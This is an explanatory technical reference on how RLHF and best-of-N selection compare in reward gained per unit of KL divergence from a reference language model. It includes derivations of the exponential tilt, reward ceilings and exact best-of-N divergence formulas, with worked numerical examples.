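# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and best-of-N selection: how they compare under a KL constraint

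## What are the two methods, and why limit how far a model moves?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and best-of-N selection are two methods for improving a language model's answers, as judged by people. Both use a reward model, a second model that scores each answer by predicting how well people would like it. RLHF trains the language model further to produce answers that score higher. Best-of-N leaves the language model unchanged, but draws N answers to each question and returns the one with the highest score. Developers usually want the results to stay close to what the original model would have produced, and they usually measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compare the methods' efficiency, we ask how much each improves the answers for a given KL divergence from the original model, and how much computation it requires.

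RLHF began with simulated robots and video games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips one to two seconds long and asked which was better. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environment, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a behaviour such as a backflip. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to language models. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, then used it to train models to summarize Reddit posts. Labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback over human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large.

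Best-of-N had a smaller part in that work. Stiennon and colleagues drew up to 2,048 summaries per post to see how far they could optimize a scoring metric before quality fell, and they called the technique inefficient. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) made it the last stage of a working system. The best model searched the web, produced 64 answers to a question and returned the one with the highest score. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied RLHF to the general instructions that customers sent to OpenAI. Labelers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. RLHF is now one part of what developers call post-training, alongside instruction fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning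 from Human Feedback*).

### From comparisons to a reward

A language model builds a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution a policy. The reference policy is the model before alignment.

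The aim is a policy whose responses have higher quality, or true reward. Nobody has a formula for quality, so developers estimate it from people's choices. Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains people could compare two items more easily than they could give one an absolute score. With text, the labeler has to read the prompt first, so showing several responses at once saves time. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

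The Bradley–Terry model turns these choices into scores. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), and that the probability of a person preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)]

Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting who will win. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that human-written demonstrations scored 0 on average.

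To build a reward model, developers usually take a copy of a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on the comparisons. For each pair, the loss is −log P, where P is the probability the reward model assigned to the labeler's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the model scores that choice 1 point above the alternative, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below (this reference's own calculation).

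The resulting score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the true reward that sometimes differs from it. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training data with about 70% accuracy. Some of the reward models' errors are systematic. When Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries by shortening them, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but their larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

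### Measuring movement in nats

Write π₀ for the reference policy and π for a new one. The KL divergence is the average, over responses from the new policy, of the log ratio of new to reference probability:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

The sum runs over all possible responses y. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each, and the new policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 · log 1.8 + 0.1 · log 0.2, which is 0.529 − 0.161, or 0.368 nats (own calculation). A policy that always gave the first response would have a divergence of log 2, or 0.693 nats. Averaging over the reference policy's responses instead of the new policy's gives 0.511 nats, so the order of the two policies matters. When there are many prompts, researchers average the divergence over them.

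### How each method works

RLHF has three steps, and Ouyang and colleagues give the sizes of theirs. They hired about 40 contractors. In the first step they trained GPT-3 to imitate human-written answers, using about 13,000 prompts, and this supervised model became the reference policy. They then trained a reward model on rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts. For the last step they used 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all. The model generated responses, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the model in small steps so that high-scoring responses became more likely. The quantity to maximise was, apart from an optional extra term,

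average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the weight β sets the price of moving away from the reference. In practice the algorithm charges the penalty token by token. Because a response's probability is a product over tokens, these charges add up to β times the log ratio for the whole response.

In this example, the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" and the reference policy can produce only four responses. The table shows each response's score and its probability under the reference policy, under a policy partway through an RLHF run, and under best-of-4. The example and calculations are this report's own.

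| Response | Proxy reward | Reference policy | During RLHF | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "It just is." | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.026 |
| B. "Because of the air." | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.215 |
| C. "Air scatters sunlight." | 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.416 |
| D. "Air scatters blue light more than red." | 3 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.344 |
| Average proxy reward | | 1.00 | 1.90 | 2.08 |
| KL divergence (nats) | | 0 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
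| Win rate against the reference | | 50% | 72.5% | 78.3% |

In the RLHF column, training has moved 0.30 of probability from A to D. With β at 0.5, D's net score (its reward minus the penalty) is now 3 − 0.5 · log 4, or 2.31. Response A is now rarer than in the reference policy, so it gets a bonus of the same size, which makes its net score 0.69. The gap between them has shrunk from 3 to 1.61, but D is still ahead, so moving more probability from A to D would raise the objective further. The objective is highest when all the net scores are equal. The policy at that point is the exponential tilt, which is the reference policy reweighted by exp(reward/β) and normalised.

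Best-of-N needs no training run. Best-of-4, for example, might draw B, A, C and B from the reference policy, score them 1, 0, 2 and 1, and return C. It returns D if at least one of the four draws is D, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 0.344. It returns A only if all four draws are A. Only the order of the scores matters, so multiplying every reward by ten would not change best-of-4, whereas in RLHF it would be equivalent to cutting β to a tenth.

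The last row of the table gives the win rate, the probability that one policy's response beats another's, as judged by people or a reward model, with ties counting as half. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) argue for using it over average reward because preference judgements alone often reveal only the order of the rewards, and a win rate, unlike an average, does not depend on their scale. Best-of-4 scores higher than the RLHF policy on both measures in this example, but it has also moved further from the reference. Judging which is more efficient requires knowing the reward–KL frontier, the highest reward attainable at each KL divergence.

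### Why limit the movement

The first reason is that a reward model is reliable only for the kind of response it was trained on. Most of Ouyang and colleagues' comparisons came from their supervised policies, meaning the reference policy or similar ones. Stiennon and colleagues say that one purpose of their KL penalty is to keep the policy from producing summaries too different from those the reward model was trained on. Outside that range, a high score may reflect an error, and raising the proxy reward further can lower the true reward, which is called over-optimisation.

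Suppose that a class of strange responses has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the reference policy. We can apply the two-response formula by treating the whole class as one outcome and everything else as the other. A policy that produces the strange class half the time must have a KL divergence of at least 0.5 · log 500 + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.999), or 2.76 nats (own calculation). A limit of 1 nat rules out this policy, however highly the reward model scores those responses, but still allows small increases in their probability.

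Developers also want to keep abilities that the reward does not measure. A model's skill at translation has little effect on how labelers rank its brainstorming, so the reward does not protect it. Ouyang and colleagues saw performance fall on several public benchmarks during RLHF, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, even with a KL penalty. They called the loss an alignment tax. The optional extra term, which kept training the model on ordinary pretraining text alongside the reward, greatly reduced the loss. So a KL penalty at a normal strength is only partial protection. Gui and colleagues add that two policies at the same KL divergence can behave very differently, and in their experiments large changes in response length did not show up in the estimated divergence.

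Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty is also meant to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. But the penalty can hinder exploration. *Ignore the KL Penalty! (2025)* argues that a uniform penalty restricts a model too much at points where the pretrained model was uncertain, and proposes weighting each token's penalty by the pretrained model's certainty. This improved results on addition problems with numbers longer than those in training. The test is narrow, but it shows that staying close to the pretrained model can hurt performance when better answers are far from its usual output.

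### The ideal policy and the trained one

Papers on this subject use "RLHF" for both an optimisation problem and the outcome of a training run, which causes much confusion. The problem has an exact solution, which is the policy with the highest average reward among all those within a given KL divergence of the reference. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) defines the solution this way and points out that, by this definition, no other policy within the limit can have a higher average reward.

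A training run only approximates the optimum, because it adjusts a finite network on a finite number of sampled responses, with settings someone has to choose, and stops at some point. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* describes direct preference optimisation, which also approximates the optimum of the same objective but trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

The reference policy, the reward model and N determine the best-of-N distribution, so it has no training error. However, it was not designed to solve the KL-constrained problem.

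Best-of-N cannot beat the ideal solution to the KL-constrained problem, but it often beats real RL runs. Stiennon and colleagues compared PPO and best-of-N policies with the same average reward. Labelers judged them similar in quality, but the PPO policy had moved further from the supervised model. In Nakano and colleagues' experiments, people preferred best-of-64 answers to the baseline model's 68% of the time, and preferred the RL model's answers to the baseline's 58% of the time. Both methods used the same reward model.

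That second comparison was far from even. Best-of-64 used much more computation per question and could look at many more websites before answering. The team had also trained the reward model mainly on responses from the baseline and from best-of-N, which may have made it less vulnerable to over-optimization by best-of-N than by RL. Even so, the results are a reason not to treat a theorem about the ideal policy as a claim about PPO. Theorists mostly compare the ideal policy with the best-of-N distribution, because both have exact descriptions, and leave the trained policy to experiments.

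Besides KL divergence, the methods differ in how much computation they use and when they use it. Stiennon and colleagues spent about 320 GPU-days on RL training for their 6.7-billion-parameter model, after which each summary took one sample. Best-of-64 skips that training but has to generate and score 64 samples for every prompt.

The third is preference data. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons, which took labelers thousands of hours, and Nakano and colleagues collected about 21,500. When both methods use one reward model, as in *WebGPT*, they share the same comparisons. The methods can require different amounts of data if one of them works with a less accurate reward model, or if a policy moves far enough during training that developers have to collect new comparisons on its latest responses.

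## What is the best policy under a KL constraint?

For a single prompt and a KL limit of Δ nats, the constrained problem is:

maximise E_π[r(y)] subject to KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ Δ

E_π[r(y)] is the average reward of responses from π. Solving the problem for every Δ traces out the reward–KL frontier. RLHF works with the penalised problem instead, in which each nat costs β:

maximise E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

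Both problems have the same solutions, and the penalised one is easier to solve.

### Deriving the exponential tilt

Written out, with Z as the normalising constant, the exponential tilt is:

π_β(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of the tilt:

r(y) = β · log[π_β(y)/π₀(y)] + β · log Z

Now put this into the penalised objective. The KL penalty is the average of β · log[π(y)/π₀(y)], so the reference probabilities cancel:

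E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_β)

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second subtracts a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π is the tilt. The tilt is therefore the only maximiser, and the maximum is β · log Z. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, points out that the proof needs no calculus, only the fact that KL divergence is non-negative. Any other policy falls short of the maximum by exactly β times its KL divergence from the tilt, as *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) notes.

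The proof assumes that Z is finite. Dymetman notes that this holds if there are finitely many responses or the rewards have an upper bound.

The table below applies the formula to the "Why is the sky blue?" example, in which responses A to D have rewards of 0 to 3 (own calculations).

| β | A | B | C | D | Average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 1.00 | 0 |
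| 2 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.288 | 0.238 | 1.55 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.314 | 0.427 | 2.08 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.041 | 0.203 | 0.749 | 2.69 | 1.40 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 2.30 |

With β at 0.5, the maximum of the penalised objective is 2.69 − 0.5 · 1.40 = 1.99. At this optimum, every response has the same net score of 1.99. The policy partway through RLHF in the earlier example scores 1.69 on the same objective. The gap of 0.30 is β times that policy's KL divergence from the tilt, which is 0.60 nats.

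The formula is much older than language models. Dymetman traces it through statistical physics, where it is the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and through control theory in the 2000s. He says that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it. Direct preference optimisation uses the rearranged version, which writes the reward as a log ratio plus a constant. Subtracting the rewards of two responses to the same prompt cancels the constant, so the method can train on comparisons without calculating Z.

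Training is still necessary even with a formula for the best policy, because computing Z requires a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens (own calculation). *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses matrix products to express the tilt exactly for a model whose next token depends only on the current one, with a reward that adds up over neighbouring pairs of tokens. Real language models and reward models lack this simple structure, so developers have to approximate the tilt.

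### How β and Δ correspond

Take any β and let Δ be the KL divergence of its tilt from the reference. Rearranging the equation above gives, for every policy π,

E_π[r(y)] = β · log Z + β · KL(π ‖ π₀) − β · KL(π ‖ π_β)

If π stays within the limit, the right-hand side is at most β · log Z + β · Δ. The tilt reaches that value because its KL divergence is Δ and its divergence from itself is zero, so it also solves the constrained problem. Yang and colleagues reach the same result with a Lagrange multiplier, and write 1/β as α(Δ).

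Lowering β until the tilt's KL divergence reaches Δ solves the problem for a given Δ. The divergence rises steadily from zero as β falls, so only one β works. In the example, a limit of 0.54 nats corresponds to a β of 1. Raising the limit above log 10, or 2.30 nats, doesn't change the policy, because it already gives D every time. In general, this threshold is minus the logarithm of the reference probability of the top-scoring responses.

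β is also the slope of the frontier. For a fixed β, the expression β · log Z + β · Δ describes a straight line in Δ. No policy can be above the line, and the tilt is on it, so the frontier touches the line at that point and has the same slope. With β at 0.5, a small increase in the KL limit buys reward at a rate of 0.5 per nat. Since a larger limit means a smaller β, each further nat buys less.

Dymetman proves that the tilt also has the lowest KL divergence among all policies with the same average reward. We can therefore measure a policy's inefficiency either as lost reward at the same divergence or as extra divergence at the same reward. The partway RLHF policy has an average reward of 1.90 at 0.416 nats. The best policy at that divergence averages 1.955, and the lowest-divergence policy with an average of 1.90 has a divergence of 0.369 nats (own calculations).

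### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the tilt as a Bayesian posterior. The reference policy is the prior, and exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence the reward gives about each response. Maximising the penalised objective is then variational inference, which means searching among the distributions a network can represent for the one closest to the posterior.

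The odds between two responses make this concrete:

π_β(D)/π_β(A) = [π₀(D)/π₀(A)] · exp[(r(D) − r(A))/β]

When β is 1, the last factor is exp 3, or about 20. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this also equals the odds that a labeler prefers D to A. The reference policy produces D a quarter as often as A, so the tilted policy produces D about five times as often as A. Setting β to 0.5 squares the factor, giving about 403, as if a second labeler had independently supplied the same evidence (own calculations).

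The KL penalty prevents the model from collapsing onto the single highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues argue that this collapse would be undesirable even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because a model that produces a full distribution can express uncertainty and variety. They concede that there is a case for wanting only the best output in tasks such as translation.

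The reading also separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it. A policy can be bad because the reward describes the wrong target, or because training failed to get close to the right one. Korbak and colleagues point out that methods that change how a model generates text, such as discarding unacceptable samples, can approximate a posterior without training. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same equivalence to AI agents, treating a whole sequence of steps as one response.

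Korbak and colleagues go further and conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that maximising reward without a KL term makes models degenerate, while some methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work well. This supports including the divergence, but it doesn't make the Bayesian description more correct than the reinforcement learning one, since the two objectives differ only by a constant and a factor of β. The Bayesian description also relies on an unusual kind of evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) calls exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood, and Bayes' theorem doesn't determine β. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little help with choosing such settings.

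They also acknowledge that it doesn't explain why average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF, as Bai and colleagues reported in 2022. A simple assumption about the reference policy's rewards produces this relationship.

### When rewards follow a normal distribution

Suppose that rewards under the reference policy are normal with mean m and standard deviation σ. Their density is proportional to exp[−(r − m)²/(2σ²)]. The tilt multiplies this by exp(r/β), and completing the square gives

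exp[−(r − m − σ²/β)²/(2σ²)]

up to a constant. This is another normal distribution with the same spread, but its mean is higher by σ²/β.

To find the KL divergence, note that the log ratio of tilted to reference probability is r/β − log Z. For a normal distribution, log Z is m/β + σ²/(2β²). The average of r under the tilt is m + σ²/β, so

KL = (m + σ²/β)/β − m/β − σ²/(2β²) = σ²/(2β²)

Solving for β gives σ/√(2 KL), and substituting this into the gain of σ²/β gives

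gain = σ · √(2 KL)

| KL (nats) | β | Gain in average reward | Reference responses scoring below the new average | Win rate against the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | σ | 1σ | 84% | 76% |
| 2 | σ/2 | 2σ | 97.7% | 92% |
| 8 | σ/4 | 4σ | 99.997% | 99.8% |

Doubling the gain takes four times the KL divergence. The first nat adds 1.41σ, while going from 7 nats to 8 adds only 0.26σ. The last row relies heavily on the normal assumption. Only about 1 in 30,000 reference responses scores at least 4σ above the mean, and an approximation that fits most responses well may be far off there. The table and these figures are this report's own calculations.

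The shape of the distribution matters much less for small movements. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) shows that with bounded rewards and a weak tilt, the gain is approximately the variance of the reward divided by β, which is the formula for normally distributed rewards. Rewards in the sky example have a variance of 1, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.50 when β is 2, and the actual gain is 0.55. When β is 0.5, it predicts 2.00, but the actual gain is 1.69 because no response scores above 3 (own calculations).

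### A ceiling on every policy

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves that the square-root formula is an upper limit for a much wider class of rewards. The condition is that rewards under the reference policy have sub-Gaussian tails, meaning that extreme rewards are no more common than under some normal distribution. Formally, there must be a σ such that, for every number λ,

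log E_π₀[exp(λ(r − m))] ≤ λ²σ²/2

The proof uses the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. For any function h of the response, and any policy π,

E_π[h] ≤ KL(π ‖ π₀) + log E_π₀[exp h]

This follows from the derivation of the tilt. The penalised objective can never exceed β · log Z, and with h as the reward and β equal to 1, that is the inequality. Now choose h to be λ(r − m), with λ positive, and apply the sub-Gaussian condition to the last term:

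λ · (E_π[r] − m) ≤ KL(π ‖ π₀) + λ²σ²/2

Dividing by λ bounds the gain by KL/λ + λσ²/2. This holds for every positive λ, so one can pick the λ that makes the bound smallest, which is √(2 KL)/σ. Each of the two terms then equals σ · √(KL/2), and their sum is

E_π[r] − m ≤ σ · √(2 KL(π ‖ π₀))

The proof holds however π was obtained, so the ceiling applies to the ideal policy, a trained network and best-of-N. Mroueh concludes that no algorithm can exceed it. The only way to raise it is to change the distribution of rewards under the reference policy.

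The σ in this result can be larger than the standard deviation. In the sky example, the tilt with β = 1 gains 1.084 at 0.536 nats, but a σ equal to the standard deviation of 1 would put the ceiling at √(2 · 0.536) ≈ 1.035. The gain is higher because the high rewards lie further from the mean than the low ones. The smallest σ that satisfies the condition is about 1.05, which puts the ceiling just above the gain (own calculations). Rewards within a range of width w always satisfy the condition with σ = w/2, which is 1.5 here, but this gives a looser ceiling.

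If the tails are thicker, the step that replaces the last term with λ²σ²/2 fails. For example, if rewards follow an exponential distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the average of exp(λr) is infinite once λ reaches 1, so the penalised problem has no best policy when β is 1 or less. For larger β the tilt exists, and it raises the average reward by 1.36, 3.51 and 10.4 at 0.5, 2 and 8 nats, compared with 1, 2 and 4 in the normal case (own calculations). Mroueh gives a bound for tails of this kind, called sub-gamma, which adds a term proportional to the KL divergence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that there may be no ceiling with still heavier tails.

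A real model with a length limit has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards are bounded and the condition technically holds. But if the particular reward model gives enormous rewards to a few very rare responses, σ may be so large that the ceiling is useless in practice.

### Near-optimal policies resemble the tilt

The frontier limits how much reward a policy can have. Yang and colleagues show that it also limits how differently a nearly optimal policy can behave. Let π_Δ be the best policy with a limit of Δ. Suppose that another policy π respects the same limit and has an average reward within ε of the best. Then

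KL(π ‖ π_Δ) ≤ α(Δ) · ε = ε/β

To prove it, write the identity from the derivation once for each policy:

E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_Δ)

E_π_Δ[r] − β · Δ = β · log Z

Subtracting the first equation from the second and rearranging gives

β · KL(π ‖ π_Δ) = (E_π_Δ[r] − E_π[r]) − β · (Δ − KL(π ‖ π₀))

The first bracket is at most ε. The second is the unused part of the KL limit, which is never negative. So the right-hand side is at most ε, and dividing by β completes the proof. If π uses the whole limit, its KL divergence from the optimum is exactly its reward shortfall divided by β.

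The partway RLHF policy, which has a KL divergence of 0.416 nats, provides a check. The optimal policy at that divergence has a β of 1.15 and earns 0.055 more reward. The partway policy's divergence from the optimum should therefore be 0.055/1.15, or 0.048 nats, and direct calculation gives the same number. By Pinsker's inequality, which bounds differences in probability by √(KL/2), the probabilities that the two policies assign to any set of responses can differ by at most 0.155. The largest difference is 0.126 (own calculations).

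The lemma helps compare methods because it turns a statement about average reward into one about the whole distribution. If best-of-N comes close to the frontier, it must give responses nearly the same probabilities as the tilt does, even though it selects them differently. The guarantee weakens as the KL limit grows. In the normal case, α(Δ) is √(2Δ)/σ, so a policy whose average reward is 0.1σ below the optimum is within 0.1 nats of the optimal policy when Δ is 0.5, but only within 0.4 nats when Δ is 8 (own calculation).

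### A limit for each prompt or for the average

The analysis so far has considered only one prompt. With many prompts, it matters whether the KL limit applies to the divergence on each prompt or to the average divergence across prompts. Yang et al. and Zhang et al. limit the divergence on every prompt, while Mroueh limits the average.

If each prompt has its own KL limit, each needs its own β, chosen so that the tilt uses the full limit. If the limit applies to the average KL across prompts, all prompts share a single β. The policy then moves further on prompts where rewards vary more between responses, since a nat of KL increases expected reward more there.

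Suppose two prompts are equally common, their rewards are normally distributed with standard deviations of 1 and 3, and Δ is 2 nats (own calculations).

| | Limit on each prompt | Limit on the average |
|---|---|---|
| β for the two prompts | 0.5 and 1.5 | 1.12 for both |
| KL on the two prompts (nats) | 2 and 2 | 0.4 and 3.6 |
| Gain on the two prompts | 2 and 6 | 0.89 and 8.05 |
| Average gain | 4.00 | 4.47 |

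The average limit allows 12% more reward for the same average KL divergence, but it does not control the divergence on individual prompts. With an average limit of 2 nats, a policy could diverge by as much as 200 nats on 1% of prompts if it matched the reference on the rest. The average limit also relies on rewards having a comparable scale across prompts. If the reward model exaggerated the differences between responses to one prompt by a factor of three, the policy would move further on that prompt for no good reason. Under separate limits, the policy would not change, because β for that prompt would triple as well.

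RLHF with a single β corresponds to a limit on the average KL divergence across prompts. Best-of-N with a fixed N is closer to a separate limit for each prompt, since its KL divergence is at most log N on every prompt. Researchers usually plot average reward against average KL divergence, where a policy that is optimal for each prompt separately can fall below the frontier. The policy in the left-hand column, for example, has an average reward of 4.00, compared with 4.47 on the frontier.

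## How far does best-of-N move a model from its reference?

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the rewards. We can therefore replace each response with its reward quantile u, the share of reference responses that score no higher, and look at how selection changes the distribution of u.

### The largest of N uniform draws

Suppose first that rewards are continuous, so that two draws never tie. The quantile of a random reference response is then uniform between 0 and 1: a tenth of responses fall in the bottom tenth, and so on. Best-of-N draws N of these quantiles and keeps the largest. The largest is below u only if all N are, which happens with probability u^N. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile:

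N · u^(N−1)

The density under the reference policy is 1 everywhere, so this expression is also the density ratio. Gui and colleagues write the best-of-N policy as the reference policy reweighted by N · u^(N−1). When N is 4, a response at the very top becomes 4 times as likely, one at the median half as likely, and one at the 10th percentile 1/250 as likely (own calculations).

The KL divergence is the average log of this ratio over the responses that best-of-N returns:

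KL = log N + (N−1) · E[log u]

Integrating log u against the density N · u^(N−1) gives −1/N, so

KL = log N − (N−1)/N

For the win rate, note that a response at quantile u beats a share u of reference responses. The win rate is therefore the average of u, which is the integral of N · u^N from 0 to 1:

win rate = N/(N+1)

We can also show this without calculus. If we add one more reference draw, the opponent, to the N draws that best-of-N makes, each of the N+1 draws is equally likely to score highest. Best-of-N loses only when the opponent scores highest, which happens with probability 1/(N+1).

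| N | KL (nats) | Win rate against the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

Neither formula depends on the prompt, the language model or the reward model, so a researcher can place best-of-N on the KL axis of a plot without measuring anything. Comparing best-of-N with a policy that samples only from the top 1/N of responses gives a rough understanding of the KL formula. That policy's divergence is exactly log N. Best-of-N sometimes returns a response from below the top 1/N, and its divergence is lower by almost 1 nat when N is large.

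The divergence grows with the logarithm of N, so each doubling of N eventually adds only about 0.69 nats. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) gives about 60,000 as the number of samples needed to reach 10 nats. In OpenAI's work on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning had typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

The win rates in the table apply when the reward model that selected the response also judges it. When people were the judges in *WebGPT*, best-of-64's win rate was 68%, far below 98.5%.

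### The formula is only an upper bound

A language model's responses are discrete, and each has a positive probability. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the distribution for this case, assuming that there are finitely many responses and that no two have the same reward. Line the responses up from lowest to highest reward, and give each a stretch of the interval from 0 to 1 as long as its reference probability. Response y then occupies the stretch from F⁻(y), the share of reference responses that score strictly lower, to F(y), its reward quantile. Drawing from the reference policy amounts to picking a uniform point and returning the response whose stretch contains it. Best-of-N picks N points and returns the response that contains the largest, so

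π_N(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

In the "Why is the sky blue?" example, response C covers the range of cumulative probability from 0.7 to 0.9. Best-of-4 therefore returns it with probability 0.9⁴ − 0.7⁴ = 0.416, as in the earlier table. The KL divergence in that example was 0.587 nats, whereas the continuous formula gives 0.636 nats (own calculations).

The exact KL divergence is never higher than log N − (N−1)/N. The density ratio x of a discrete response is the average of N · u^(N−1) over its stretch, and the KL divergence is the sum of x · log x over the stretches, each weighted by its length. Because x · log x is convex, its value at an average is at most the average of its values. Replacing N · u^(N−1) with its average on each stretch therefore cannot raise the total, which is log N − (N−1)/N before the replacement.

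Mroueh derives the same bound from the fact that applying the same operation to two distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them (the data-processing inequality). Here the operation maps each point on the interval to a response and discards the point's position within its stretch. His proof also covers tied rewards. Equality holds if the rewards are continuous and each belongs to a single response, because the mapping then loses no information.

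Papers had treated the formula as exact since at least 2020, when Stiennon and colleagues used it in their work on summaries. Beirami and colleagues describe the continuity assumption as implicit in OpenAI's derivation, but OpenAI's post states it in a parenthesis that requires a distribution with "no point masses". A language model's distribution over responses consists entirely of point masses, so the assumption does not hold.

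To show how wrong the formula can be, Beirami and colleagues take a model with two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-N returns the worse one only if all N draws produce it, which has probability 1/2^N. The KL divergence is therefore

KL = log 2 − h(1/2^N), where h(p) = −p · log p − (1−p) · log(1−p)

The entropy term h shrinks towards zero as N grows, so the divergence approaches log 2 (0.693 nats) and never exceeds it. The values below are this report's own calculations from their expressions.

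| N | Exact KL | KL formula | Exact win rate | N/(N+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 71.9% | 80.0% |
| 16 | 0.69 | 1.84 | 75.0% | 94.1% |
| 64 | 0.69 | 3.17 | 75.0% | 98.5% |

By N = 16 the policy almost always returns the better response, so further samples change almost nothing. The win rate levels off at 75% because the reference policy also produces the better response half the time, and those comparisons are ties. Beirami and colleagues prove that N/(N+1) is an upper bound on the win rate in general.

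Tied rewards can produce the same numbers in a model with millions of responses as in a model with only two. Suppose the reward is 1 for answers that pass a test and 0 for the rest, half of the reference model's answers pass, and best-of-N breaks ties at random. Selection then changes the balance between the two groups but keeps the relative probabilities within each group the same. The divergence is again at most log 2 (own calculation).

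### When the formula is accurate

With distinct rewards, the formula works well as long as best-of-N is unlikely to draw the same response twice. Beirami and colleagues prove that the gap between the formula and the exact divergence satisfies

gap ≤ 2N(N−1) · Σ π₀(y)²

The sum is the probability that two independent draws from the reference model are identical. Because N draws contain N(N−1)/2 pairs, the bound equals four times the expected number of identical pairs. If no response has probability above δ, the sum is at most δ, and the gap is at most 2N(N−1)δ.

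Long answers usually meet this condition. Even if a model gave every token of its most likely 100-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer would have a probability of about 1 in 38,000. If no answer were likelier than that, the formula would be off by at most 0.013 nats at N = 16. The bound becomes very loose for large N. With 38,000 equally likely responses and N = 1,000, the bound on the gap is 53 nats, while the actual gap is about 0.00003 nats (own calculations). Beirami and colleagues give a more useful rule of thumb, which is to multiply N by the reference probability of the response that best-of-N returned. The formula is close if the product is far below 1, but may be badly wrong if it is far above 1.

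The gap between the formula and the actual divergence grows without limit whenever the top-scoring response has a positive probability, which Beirami and colleagues write as ε∞. Once N is large enough, best-of-N returns that response almost every time and its divergence approaches log(1/ε∞), while the formula keeps rising with log N. For large N the gap is therefore about log(N · ε∞) − 1, which is 5.2 nats in the two-response example at N = 1,000 (own calculation).

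The exact divergence can rise in steps as N grows. In one of Beirami and colleagues' examples, there are five possible responses. The best has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. At N = 100, best-of-N nearly always returns the best of the four common responses, and the divergence has levelled off at about 1.4 nats, whereas the formula gives 3.6 (own calculations). The divergence climbs again only when N approaches 10,000 and the rare response starts to appear among the samples.

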